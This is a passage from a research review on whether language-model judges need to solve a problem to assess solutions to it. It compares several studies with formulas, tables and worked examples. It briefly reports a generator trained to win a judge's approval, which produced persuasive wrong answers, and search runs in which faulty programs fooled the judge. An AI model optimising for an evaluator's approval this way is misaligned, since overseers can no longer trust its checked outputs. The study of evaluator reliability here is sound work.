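Zhou and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in 2025, with single answers instead of pairs. They used GPT-4o and 14 open-weight Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The 12 benchmarks contained 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level exam questions, and 901 natural-language reasoning problems, such as deciding whether a conclusion follows from a short passage.

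Every model attempted every problem 64 times, and the share of right answers was its solve rate. The difficulty of a problem *x* was the average solve rate over the models:

*d*(*x*) = (1/*n*) × Σ (solve rate of model *i* on *x*),

where *n* is the number of models. A high *d* means an easy problem. If a third of the models always solve a problem and the rest never do, *d* is 0.33.

Each model then judged answers from all 15 models, including its own. For every problem and generator, Zhou and colleagues drew 8 of the 64 answers, with four right and four wrong where possible. The judge saw no reference answer. It wrote an explanation and then called the answer correct or incorrect. Each judge gave about 280,000 verdicts in mathematics alone. The researchers scored the judges by balanced accuracy.

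Across all problems, better solvers were clearly better judges. The relationship was nearly linear in mathematics and on the exam questions, and somewhat less so in natural-language reasoning. The relationship changed when the researchers separated the problems by difficulty. In the table, *r* is the correlation coefficient, which is 1 when all the points lie on a rising straight line.

| Problems | *d* | How judging varies with the judge's own solve rate |
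|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.1 to 0.3 | In mathematics, balanced accuracy rises until the judge solves 10–20% of problems, then levels off near 0.65. In the other two areas it is flat. |
| Medium | 0.4 to 0.5 | Nearly a straight line in all three areas, with *r* above 0.9. |
| Easy | 0.8 to 0.9 | A straight line up to a solve rate of about 0.9. Above that, judges with similar solve rates differ widely. |

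The levelling-off on hard mathematics, where judging no longer improves with solving, does not support the argument about local checks. That argument predicts that weak solvers can judge well, but here the strong solvers judge badly. A judge with a balanced accuracy of 0.65 might accept 70% of right answers and reject 60% of wrong ones. If one answer in five is right, only about 30% of the answers it accepts are right. Zhou and colleagues found that on the hardest problems GPT-4o was hardly more useful for filtering answers than Qwen2.5-7B, because neither helped much.

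It is useful to compare these results with a judge that does nothing but re-solve. Suppose it solves a share *s* of the problems, accepts an answer only if it matches its own, and never makes the same mistake as the generator. It accepts a share *s* of the right answers and rejects all the wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy is

(1 + *s*) ÷ 2.

This is also a straight line, so the pattern on medium problems is consistent with re-solving but doesn't prove it. On hard mathematics, a judge that re-solved each problem would reach 0.65 at a solve rate of 30% and keep improving as its solve rate rose. The real judges levelled off instead. They may have made the same mistakes as the generators, or they may have accepted a convincing solution when they could have worked out that it was wrong.

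Natural-language reasoning offers more direct evidence of re-solving, because judges did worse than chance on the hard problems there. Some of these problems have only three possible answers, which are yes, no and uncertain. A judge that always solves such a problem wrongly, and accepts only answers that match its own, rejects every right answer and accepts about half the wrong ones. Its acceptance rate is 0 and its detection rate is 0.5, so its balanced accuracy is 0.25. Zhou and colleagues explain the scores below 0.5 this way. With ten options, the same judge would reject about eight in nine wrong answers and have a balanced accuracy of 0.44, and with open-ended answers it would come close to 0.5. This explains why scores didn't fall below chance in the other two areas.

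Nearly every model can solve the easy problems, so the results for them, apart from the high-end threshold, provide little evidence about whether a model must be able to solve a problem to judge it. However, they show that two models can be almost equally good at solving problems and still differ a lot as judges.

### Checking one's own answers and other models' answers

Balanced accuracy describes the judge alone. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, wanted to know how much a generator benefits from having a particular judge. In their setup, the generator keeps producing answers until the judge accepts one. Let *s* be the generator's solve rate, and *A* and *D* the judge's acceptance and detection rates. If there is no limit on the number of attempts, the accepted answer is right with probability

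precision = *sA* ÷ (*sA* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *D*)),

and the judge's *gain* is this precision minus *s*. For example, a generator that is right half the time, with a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 60% of wrong ones, ends up right 69% of the time, a gain of 19 points. Lu and colleagues tested the formula on 144 pairs of generator and judge. With up to ten attempts per problem, it predicted the actual improvement well.

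The comparison of solving with judging covered 21 models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. All were trained further after their initial training on text. The nine datasets included school and competition mathematics, factual questions, sudoku, logic puzzles and matrix multiplication. Each model judged its own answers, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families.

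Better solvers gave more accurate verdicts overall. However, much of this correlation could be automatic when models judge their own answers. If a model accepts every answer it writes, its verdicts are exactly as accurate as its answers, and its gain is zero.

Better solvers accepted a larger share of the wrong answers written by themselves or by other models in their family, but a slightly smaller share of those from other families. The gains from checking answers were smallest when a model checked its own, and better solvers gained no more from doing so than weaker ones. The gains were largest when the judge and the generator came from different families, and stronger models were more effective judges in that setting.

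Lu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results of self-checking. The first is that a judge favours solutions resembling its own. They compared models' solutions using a numerical representation of the text and found that the more similar the judge's and the generator's solutions were, the more wrong answers the judge accepted. Across families, the gain also fell as similarity rose. The second explanation is that strong models already check their work while solving, which would leave fewer catchable errors for a second check to find. Phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. These phrases are only a rough sign of checking, since a model can write "wait" without examining anything.

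Self-checking gains also decline partly because a better solver has less room to improve. With the same judge as before (*A* = 0.9, *D* = 0.6), a generator that is right 90% of the time improves to 95%, a gain of 5 points instead of 19. This can't be the whole explanation, because the share of wrong answers accepted also rises, which is a separate problem.

Similarly, some of the advantage of checking other families may come from the generator's weakness rather than the difference in family. When one of the strongest models judges other families, it mostly reads answers from weaker generators, and Zhou and colleagues found that weaker generators' errors are easier to catch. The families also overlap, since the DeepSeek models in the study are built on Qwen models.

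Judges also brought larger gains on mathematics problems, sudoku and logic puzzles than on factual questions or matrix multiplication. Lu and colleagues point out that confirming a fact takes much the same knowledge as recalling it, and that there is no shortcut for checking a matrix product comparable to the one for checking a completed sudoku. The difference gives some support to the premise that checking a solution can take less ability than finding one, at least in mathematics and logic. But the puzzles were small enough that finding a solution was not very hard either. The logic puzzles had at most eight variables, and so at most 256 possible assignments, and the sudoku grids had only 12 empty cells.

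### Judging less accurately than solving

A correlation between solving and judging across models doesn't show which task the models do better. If three models solved 40%, 60% and 80% of a problem set and judged 35%, 55% and 75% of the answers correctly, the two scores would be perfectly correlated, even though every model was worse at judging.

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, found that models often judge less accurately than they solve. That finding is therefore compatible with the strong correlations that Zhou and colleagues and Lu and colleagues found. It also fits the coding results in *JudgeBench*, but not the mathematics results, where all four models scored higher as judges than as solvers.

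Whether a model judges better than it solves depends heavily on which answers it has to judge. With the same solve rate, it will do well on mostly obvious failures and badly on nearly correct solutions with a small error. If models miss such errors even on problems they can solve, then being able to solve a problem isn't *sufficient* for judging solutions to it, though this leaves open whether it is necessary.

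*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) reports a more hopeful result for small judges. It tested 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on two generators' answers to questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning. Microsoft's Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, was right in 89.6% of its verdicts, and Qwen3-4B in 87.8%. But every judge received the reference answer, and often a worked solution too, so judging mathematics was largely a matter of comparing two answers. Thirteen judges were tested both with extended reasoning and with verdicts of at most ten tokens, and 8 of them did better on mathematics with the short verdicts. The prompt for these short verdicts told them to focus only on the final answer.

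These results therefore don't show that a small model can judge what it can't solve. The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret without the share of correct answers in each dataset. On the school problems in GSM8K, one generator was correct 95.5% of the time and the other 82.5%, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been right 89% of the time.

When given the reference answer and limited to ten-token verdicts, Qwen3 judges with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters scored 87.6%, 89.0% and 89.5%. These small differences may indicate that larger models judge better mainly because they can work out the answer, since supplying it should then close much of the gap. A proper test would need the same judges' results on the same answers without the reference. Laddha and colleagues leave judging without a reference, which they call a distinct and harder task, for future work.

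### What a correlation across models leaves open

Models that solve more problems are often larger, have had more or better training, and are better at following long arguments. All of this could improve their judging even if they never used their ability to solve the problem at hand. Suppose that solving and judging each have a correlation of 0.95 with general ability and no other connection. The correlation between them would then be

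0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90,

which is about as strong as the correlation on medium problems in the study by Zhou and colleagues. A high *r* by itself can't distinguish this case from one in which judges need to solve the problem.

The number of models is also small. For 15 independent models, an observed *r* of 0.90 is consistent with a true value anywhere from about 0.72 to 0.97. The real uncertainty is greater because several of the models belong to the same family and share much of their design and training data. The thousands of problems and verdicts make each model's scores more precise but don't add to the number of models.

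Comparing versions of the same model removes some of these differences. Lu and colleagues compared Qwen models before and after the training that teaches them to reason. On average, this training raised solving accuracy by 8.2 points for Qwen2.5 and 35.4 points for Qwen3. It also made the models more useful for judging other families' answers but less useful for judging their own. Model size stayed the same, so it can't explain these changes. The improvement on other families' answers fits the idea that better solving leads to better judging, but the same training could have improved both skills separately.

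Further training on judging can raise a model's judging accuracy without making the model larger. Tan and colleagues tested a judge that Skywork had trained from Llama-3.1-8B on examples of judgments. It picked the right answer in 53.4% of the pairs in *JudgeBench*, compared with 40.9% for the original model with a general judging prompt. A score-only judge built from the same original model reached 62.3%, close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 64.3%. The scoring method favored the score-only judge, however, because it rates each answer separately, so reversing the order of the answers can't make its choices conflict. Both trained judges may also have become better solvers, so these results don't establish that judging ability can be completely independent of solving ability.

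Most of the models in these comparisons date from 2024 and early 2025. Zhou and colleagues tested two reasoning models but did not examine the link between solving and judging in them. Reasoning models could strengthen or weaken that link, because they have room both to solve a problem from scratch before giving a verdict and to check each line more carefully.

### From final answers to steps

In the studies by Zhou and colleagues, Lu and colleagues, and Laddha and colleagues, a solution counts as correct if its final answer is right. *JudgeBench* also pairs right results with wrong ones, using tests to check whether programs are correct. Solving a problem again can show whether an answer is right but not where a solution goes wrong, so one might expect solving ability to be less closely linked to judging steps than to judging answers.

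Scoring judges by final answers may also have hidden some good judging on hard problems. A perfect step judge would reject solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step, and each rejection would count as a mistake. If such solutions were as common as in the OlympiadBench part of *ProcessBench* (32.2% of those with right answers), the judge would have a balanced accuracy of 0.84 instead of 1. At the Omni-MATH rate of 51.8%, it would score 0.74. Zhou and colleagues used different generators and problems, so these figures don't carry over exactly. But they suggest that part of the levelling-off near 0.65 could come from defining a correct solution by its final answer, which would lower the scores of the most careful judges the most.

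The step-level results from trained judges agree with the answer-level correlations but are no more decisive. The larger GenPRM judges outscored the smaller ones after training on the same data. Larger models usually solve more problems, so this would be expected if judging steps depended on solving the problem, but also if larger models were just better at reading an argument closely. Telling these explanations apart requires comparing a single judge's performance on problems it can solve with its performance on those it can't.

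## Whether a judge fails on the problems it cannot solve

Comparing a judge with itself removes the differences in size and training that complicate comparisons between models. But because the problems a judge can't solve are mostly hard ones, the comparison has to hold difficulty fixed. These invented counts, for one judge and 200 traces, show what can go wrong otherwise:

| Problems | Judge can solve: right verdicts | Judge can solve: wrong verdicts | Judge can't solve: right verdicts | Judge can't solve: wrong verdicts |
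|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Hard | 6 | 4 | 54 | 36 |
| All | 87 | 13 | 63 | 37 |

The judge gets 13% of the traces wrong for problems it can solve and 37% wrong for problems it can't, but the whole gap comes from difficulty. Whether or not it can solve the problem, it gets 10% of the traces wrong on easy problems and 40% wrong on hard ones.

To fill in such a table with real data, researchers could measure each problem's difficulty by how often *other* models solve it. They would need separate tables for correct and faulty traces, since a lenient judge does well on correct traces whether or not it can solve the problems.

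### Agreement with experts in *No Free Labels*

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) compared judges with human experts on 200 questions. Forty were mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark, MT-Bench. The other 160 were new questions about business and finance, which took about an hour each to write. Six models answered every question, and three analysts with finance degrees labelled each response, with a human-written solution they could consult. A response with any wrong part counted as wrong. Dropping the ambiguous cases left 1,036 responses.

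Five of the models then judged these responses. The analysts' label for a model's own response showed whether it had answered that question correctly. Krumdick and colleagues measured agreement between judge and analysts by Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of responses on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A κ of 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

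| Judge | No reference: answered correctly | No reference: answered wrongly | Human reference: answered correctly | Human reference: answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.59 |

Without a reference, four of the five judges agreed much less with the analysts on questions they had answered wrongly. The exception, Yi, did poorly on both groups. (The margins of error run from 0.06 to 0.12 either way.)

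Part of this drop may come from how κ is calculated, because κ depends on the share of responses that are right. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of right responses and rejects 70% of wrong ones. Its κ is 0.50 if half of the responses are right, but only 0.31 if 15% are. When a judge fails a question, other models probably fail it more often too, which would lower κ even if the judge's two rates stayed the same. The responses also include the judge's own, and a judge that always accepts its own response judges that response correctly only on questions it got right.

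A second test avoids the problem with the mix by having the judges choose between two responses, exactly one of which was right. GPT-4o's κ was still higher on questions it had answered correctly (0.51) than on the others (0.28), and so was Phi-4's (0.60 against 0.22). This time the exception was Qwen2.5-7B, whose κ was slightly lower on the questions it had answered correctly (0.12 against 0.16).

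The human-written reference closed most or all of the gap for the four judges that had shown one on single responses. GPT-4o agreed with the analysts slightly more on the questions it had answered wrongly than on those it had answered correctly. The responses were the same as before, so the earlier low agreement can't be due only to their being too long or intricate to follow, unless the reference meant the judges no longer had to follow them.

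### A weak correlation and a large gap

Lin and colleagues drew almost the opposite conclusion from their low question-by-question correlations, namely that a model's judging ability is largely independent of its solving ability. For each question they recorded whether the judge answered it correctly (*G*), whether its verdict was right (*J*), and whether the answer it judged was right (*A*). They then calculated the partial correlation

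*r*(*G*,*J* | *A*) = (*r*_GJ − *r*_GA *r*_JA) ÷ √((1 − *r*_GA²)(1 − *r*_JA²)),

which removes the linear effect of *A* but not that of difficulty. On the 1,400 exam questions they took from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, it was 0.28 for Llama-3.1-405B.

For yes-or-no variables, a correlation of that size can occur even when a judge is much more accurate on the questions it solves than on the rest. Suppose a judge solves 70% of the questions, and its verdicts are right 85% of the time on those and 60% of the time on the others. The correlation between solving a question and judging it correctly is then only 0.27. The rates Lin and colleagues published for MMLU-Pro show gaps of this kind. The table gives acceptance rates (*A*) and detection rates (*D*) in percent.

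| Judge | Solved: *A* | Solved: *D* | Balanced accuracy | Not solved: *A* | Not solved: *D* | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95 | 75 | 85.0 | 60 | 51 | 55.5 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 96 | 60 | 78.0 | 74 | 31 | 52.5 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 97 | 57 | 77.0 | 77 | 34 | 55.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90 | 46 | 68.0 | 73 | 41 | 57.0 |

Across all 11 judges, balanced accuracy is between 68% and 85% on questions the judge solved and between 52.5% and 58%, barely better than chance, on those it didn't. These results are compatible with those of Krumdick and colleagues, and they make "largely independent" look too strong.

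### Errors a model can't repair

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested newer models on a related task. They took responses by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult requests, such as programming, mathematics and logic problems, and had Gemini 3 Flash insert errors, for example by reversing a condition in a program. They then had Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B each try to improve the damaged responses, once with feedback explaining how to fix the error and once without.

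The researchers selected cases in which Qwen3-8B repaired the error with the feedback but not without it, so a judge comparing the two attempts should prefer the one made with feedback. Gemini 3 Flash preferred that attempt in 87.7% of the cases where Gemini could repair the error without feedback, and in 72.2% of the cases where Gemini also needed the feedback.

The judge wrote neither of the attempts it compared, which is a strength of this design. However, repairing an error without help requires noticing it, which is already a form of judging. A well-hidden error would make both the repair and the verdict fail, so the gap may not reflect an inability to solve the original problem. The judge's 72.2% is also still fairly high, particularly since it could declare a tie, which counted as a failure. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced the labels, and it agreed well with human annotators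 on a sample of 94 (κ = 0.81).

None of these three studies holds difficulty fixed. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) does so by giving different judges the same problem, which is to write a program that merges overlapping or touching intervals. Claude Opus 4.8 solved it in one of three attempts, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it in all three. Each model then judged programs in a search that kept those with the highest scores. With Opus as the judge, 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 of 96 in another were faulty but scored highly, compared with only 4 of 96 with Haiku.

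Here the weaker model was the better judge of a task that it happened to solve more reliably, which general ability can't explain. It is a single task, though, with only one run for Haiku, and the two judges saw different programs. (Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators.)

### A simple model of re-solving

If a judge checks a trace by solving the problem itself, that would explain why it fails on exactly the problems it can't solve. As an illustration, a hypothetical judge works out its own answer independently of the trace and accepts the trace only if the two answers match. It reaches the right answer with probability *p*. When it is wrong, it reaches the same wrong answer as a faulty trace with probability *c*.

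The judge accepts a correct trace only when it solves the problem. It accepts a wrong one only when it fails, which has probability 1 − *p*, and also lands on the same wrong answer. So

acceptance rate = *p*

detection rate = 1 − (1 − *p*)*c*

| *p* | *c* | Acceptance rate | Detection rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
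| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The model predicts that on hard problems, where *p* is low, the judge rejects most correct answers and, if it tends to make the same mistakes as the generator (high *c*), accepts many wrong ones. The effect of *c* shrinks as the judge solves the problem more often.

In the counting problem, a judge that misses 96 when counting the multiples of 6 gets 23 and rejects a correct trace that ends in 24. A judge that doesn't subtract the overlap gets 28 and accepts the double-counting trace. Failing to subtract the overlap is a natural mistake, so *c* would probably be high for that trace.

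A judge of this kind does better than chance only if

*p* > (1 − *p*)*c*,

which means that it has to be more likely to reach the right answer than the trace's wrong one. With *p* = 0.3, *c* has to be below about 0.43.

### Do judges really re-solve?

Some judges solve the problem themselves because they are prompted to. In one prompt from *ODSA* (2026), the judge sees only a problem and a proposed final answer, and is told to try to refute the answer and then solve the problem to confirm. Other judges seem to do this by default. Zhou and colleagues describe cases in which a judge wrote its own solution for comparison and rejected a correct answer when its own solution was wrong.

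A judge told to re-solve a problem may not do so independently. Chenyu Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, derives a test from the fact that *c* can't exceed 1. A judge that re-solves independently can accept at most a share 1 − *p* of wrong answers, so if a judge accepts more, the proposed answer must have influenced it. In an experiment with school mathematics problems, this limit was about 7%. The judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when told to work the problem out with the proposed answer in view, and 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one.

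The wrong answers in this experiment were unusually persuasive because they came from a model trained to get the judge's approval. Still, the judge could solve nearly all of the problems, and it made mistakes because it didn't use that ability.

Lin and colleagues' results also show that judges don't simply solve the problem again and compare answers. On MMLU-Pro questions they had answered wrongly, the 11 judges accepted between 60% and 85% of right answers. A judge that got those questions wrong again and accepted only answers matching its own would have accepted none of the right ones. The judges may have solved some of the questions on the second try, but they also accepted about half or more of the wrong answers, which looks more like a tendency to agree.

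When Lin and colleagues gave each judge its own earlier answer as the reference, the partial correlation between solving and judging rose by 0.35 on average, and from 0.28 to 0.57 for Llama-3.1-405B on MMLU-Pro. The size of the change suggests that the judges had not already been relying on their own answers. On MMLU-Pro, giving judges their own answers improved judging only for models that solved more than about half of the questions.

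Krumdick and colleagues found that when GPT-4o chose between two responses with its own answer as the reference, its κ rose from 0.51 to 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly and fell from 0.28 to 0.14 on the others.

The same thing happened in Gozel's experiment when Opus had to write its own program first and accept only programs that matched it. On the interval task, no faulty programs scored highly after this change. Opus's program was correct in the run that recorded it, but this was partly luck, since Opus had succeeded in only one of three attempts. On a second task, parsing durations, Opus's program accepted malformed input, and the number of faulty programs that scored highly rose from 37 and 41 out of 96 to 50 and 75.

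### Telling re-solving from local checking

Some traces would show which method a judge is using, such as the one that miscounts both the multiples of 6 and the overlap but still reaches 15 + 12 − 3 = 24. A judge that re-solves the problem correctly gets 24 and accepts the trace, while a judge that checks each step locally rejects the count of 15. Researchers could also cut off a trace before its answer. A re-solving judge would then have no final answer to compare with its own, but a judge could still check the remaining steps locally.

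The most direct test is to have the judge solve each problem separately, then examine its verdicts on the problems it gets wrong. A judge that re-solves the problem will accept or reject a trace according to whether it agrees with the judge's own answer, whereas a judge that checks the steps locally will accept a sound trace even when it contradicts that answer.

Re-solving is less useful for judging proofs. Two correct proofs of the same statement can have almost no lines in common, so having its own proof may help a judge little in deciding whether another is sound. Re-solving has a similar limitation when the judge must label individual steps, even for problems with short answers, because the judge can compare intermediate results only where its own solution calculates the same things as the trace.

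A system can also prevent the judge from re-solving the whole problem by restricting what the judge sees. In *Solver Agent* (2026), which uses language models for calculations in theoretical physics, a step checker receives only the step and the earlier results it relies on. The checker may derive the step again by another route or test it on special cases. This takes some solving, but only of that step.

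The studies by Krumdick, Lin, Don-Yehiya and their colleagues all look at verdicts on whole responses, so they can't show whether judging the steps of a proof depends less on being able to solve the problem than judging a final answer does.

If a misunderstanding keeps a model from solving a problem, a faulty step that rests on the same misunderstanding will look right to it, even if it judges the step without re-solving the problem. In Gozel's interval task, the faulty programs merged (1, 2) with (3, 4), which do not touch. Opus found the line responsible and correctly described what it did, but treated the intervals as touching and so praised the line. Similarly, a judge that assumes two counts can always be added will pass step 3 of the double-counting trace on a local check.

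### What a reference gives the judge

A reference might help a judge understand the problem, or it might just give the judge an answer to match. For verdicts on final answers, the evidence mostly suggests that the judge is matching.

Krumdick and colleagues edited some of the human-written references to end in a wrong answer. Judges that had answered the questions correctly themselves still usually followed the wrong reference and rejected correct responses. Their κ was 0.56 without a reference and 0.22 with a wrong one. Whether the reference was correct mattered more than who wrote it, since GPT-4o's answers worked about as well as human ones once people had checked them.

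Krumdick and colleagues took 40 reference answers written by GPT-4 from MT-Bench, and 15 of them were wrong or inconsistent. One gives the area of the triangle with corners (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as 0 because of a sign error. The area is 3, so a judge that matches answers to this reference would mark a correct answer wrong.

Matching also fails when the reference is incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined judges that checked 624 answers to factual questions against references. The judges accepted only 5 wrong answers but rejected 66 right ones, mostly because the references didn't cover them.

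Matching an answer to a reference takes some skill, because the judge has to recognise when two differently worded answers agree. In the test with pairs of responses, picking the response whose text was more similar to the reference gave a κ of at most 0.38, while Llama-3.3-70B reached 0.87 with the same references. But this skill is different from solving the problem, since *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) reports that models judged accurately with a reference even when they had first answered the question wrongly.

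A weak judge with a reference can therefore beat a strong judge without one. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), which concerns solar-cell research, Qwen3-14B had a κ of 0.673 when given the answer key, while Claude Opus had a κ of 0.557 without it and rejected 30.7% of correct answers. Opus mainly lacked information here, because the answers depended on statistics about a collection of papers that it couldn't check.

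Information can help a judge even when it doesn't include the answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compares judges that see only a system's output with judges that also see the material needed to assess it. On one fact-checking benchmark, the worst judge with the material had a balanced accuracy of 0.775, and the best without it had 0.587. For an open research question, no reference exists, so a judge may have to assess a proposed solution by its consequences.

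The human-written references in *No Free Labels* contained full solutions as well as answers, so they may have helped the judges understand the problem as well as match the final answer. The analysts had used the same references for their labels, which could have further raised their agreement with the judges. Researchers could separate understanding from answer matching by using traces that reach the right answer through a wrong step, because the answer alone can't expose the error.

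Even a worked solution might only give the judge more to match. If the trace reaches 15 + 12 − 3 = 24 and the solution counts 16 multiples of 6, the judge can reject the 15 by comparing the two counts. A fairer test would use a solution that takes another route. Every block of 24 consecutive integers contains six that are divisible by 6 or 8, and the numbers from 1 to 96 form four such blocks, so there are 24 in total, since 97 to 99 add none. This solution never counts the multiples of 6, so if it helped a judge find the error in the count of 15, it would have given the judge more than an answer to match.

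## How verdicts go wrong on hard problems

Hard problems seem to make judges more likely both to reject correct reasoning and to accept wrong reasoning. Some results show judges rejecting more correct answers as problems get harder, while others show weak judges approving almost every step. Part of the confusion is that "hard" can describe a difficult problem, an error that is difficult to spot because a strong generator made it, or a task that is too much for a particular judge. These usually occur together, since the problems that are too hard for most judges are also the ones people give to the strongest generators.

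### Difficult problems and rejected answers

Zhou and colleagues compared 15 models and sorted the problems into four equal groups by how often the models solved them. In all three subject areas, judges accepted a steadily larger share of correct answers from the hardest group to the easiest. The share of wrong answers they detected showed no clear trend. When both rates were calculated for each problem separately, acceptance of correct answers was lower on hard problems and varied more from one problem to the next.

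A judge that re-solves the problem would show much the same fall in acceptance. In the simple model of re-solving, if the judge's chance of solving the problem (*p*) falls from 0.9 to 0.3, acceptance falls by 60 percentage points. Detection falls by only 12 points if a failed attempt has a 0.2 chance (*c*) of giving the same wrong answer as the trace. That value is plausible for mathematics, where many different wrong answers are possible.

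The model fits less well on problems with few answer options. With three or four options, two wrong answers match by chance a third to a half of the time, so detection should fall by 20 to 30 points. Zhou and colleagues found no consistent trend on these problems either. Re-solving therefore explains the acceptance rates better than the detection rates.

One example shows how a judge's own wrong solution can lead it to reject a correct one. Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one of each colour, with the same five colours in both bags. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. Bob chooses from six balls, two of which share a colour, and returning either of those two makes the bags match, so the answer is 1/3. The models got it right in only 7.5% of attempts.

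Qwen2.5-3B answered 1/3. GPT-4o, as the judge, accepted that there were six possible choices and that the solution had correctly identified two favourable ones. It then rejected the solution on the grounds that the probability should be 1/5, because Bob had to return one specific ball out of the six, though that would give 1/6. The two counts it had accepted were enough to check the last step (2/6 = 1/3), but it relied on its own answer instead.

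Another example suggests that some of these rejections are not really mistakes. The premises state that platypuses are mammals, and the question is whether it follows that they are reptiles. The answer in the key is "Uncertain", presumably because no premise rules out a mammal that is also a reptile. Qwen2.5-72B judged the generator's reasoning mostly correct but rejected its answer, "Uncertain", in favour of "No", as many people would. Only 12% of the models' attempts matched the key, so the problem counts as one of the hardest, but its difficulty comes from a convention about background knowledge. Nobody has counted how many of the hardest problems are like this.

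The flat detection rates may also be a feature of older judges. Zhou and colleagues separately tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode. Their acceptance rates followed the usual pattern, but their detection rates were also lower on hard problems. The researchers think this is because longer reasoning helps the judge find errors on easy problems. For judges of this kind, difficulty therefore affects both rates. These results are from 2025 and cover only two models from one family.

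### Strong generators and missed errors

To isolate the effect of the generator, Zhou and colleagues compared detection only on problems that every generator got wrong at least once. They drew one wrong answer per problem from each generator, so each judge assessed answers to the same problems for every generator, and they repeated the draw eight times.

Detection fell sharply as the generators got stronger. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's. Nearly every judge showed the same pattern in all three subject areas. Acceptance, measured on problems that every generator had solved at least once, was mostly above 70% and rose a little with the generator's strength.

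Such a low detection rate is hard to explain if the judge re-solves each problem independently, because its detection rate then can't be lower than its solve rate. Qwen2.5-72B rejected only 17% of Qwen3-32B's wrong answers, so it would have to solve at most 17% of these problems. That seems low, even though the selection favours hard problems. More likely, the judge often did not work independently.

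Faulty labels could make the drop look larger than it is. A strong generator's answer that is marked wrong is more likely than a weaker generator's to be a right answer that the automatic check failed to recognise. But faulty labels could explain the whole drop only if at least three quarters of the Qwen3-32B answers marked wrong were right, and the researchers had rechecked such answers with several other programs and two language models.

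The following problem illustrates more clearly what strong generators do differently. Paul and Jesse each choose one of the first six primes at random, and the task is to find the probability that their sum is even. The sum is even if both choose 2 (1 of 36 outcomes) or both choose an odd prime (25 outcomes), so the probability is 26/36, or 13/18.

Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, then added in the case with an odd sum and concluded that the probability was 1. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction, worked out 13/18 itself and rejected the solution. GPT-4o's solution contained a false claim near the start, that both numbers must be odd because there is only one even prime, but its reasoning was consistent from there. Qwen2.5-72B repeated the false claim, confirmed that 5 × 5 = 25 and 6 × 6 = 36, and accepted the solution as logically sound.

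This judge had solved the problem when judging the other trace. It could also have caught the error with a local check, since 2 + 2 = 4 refutes the claim. But unlike Llama's trace, GPT-4o's did not contain its own refutation. A strong generator's trace can therefore be hard to judge even when the problem is not hard to solve.

The same effect limits how much a judge can improve the accuracy of a strong generator's answers. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o judge answers from Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B to fairly easy mathematics problems, and kept only those it accepted. The gap in accuracy between the two generators shrank from 10.3 points to 2.5, because the smaller one's errors were easier to remove. When the generator was Qwen2.5-72B, filtering raised accuracy by at most about 10 points, whether the judge was GPT-4o or the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

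Pandit and colleagues found a similar pattern on olympiad problems when GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judged one another's solutions. All three judges most easily caught the errors of Claude, which wrote only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72. But Gemini's errors were the hardest to catch, even for GPT-5, although GPT-5 wrote more fully correct solutions than Gemini did.

### Weak judges and missed errors

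As the scores on *Hard2Verify* showed, weak judges accept nearly every step, right or wrong, so nearly all of their mistakes are missed errors rather than rejections of correct steps.

The benchmark counts a step as wrong if it rests on an earlier error, but that rule can't explain all of these misses. A judge needs to mark only one step wrong to reject a faulty solution, yet the published scores imply that Llama-3.3-70B rejected only 26 of the 158 faulty solutions.

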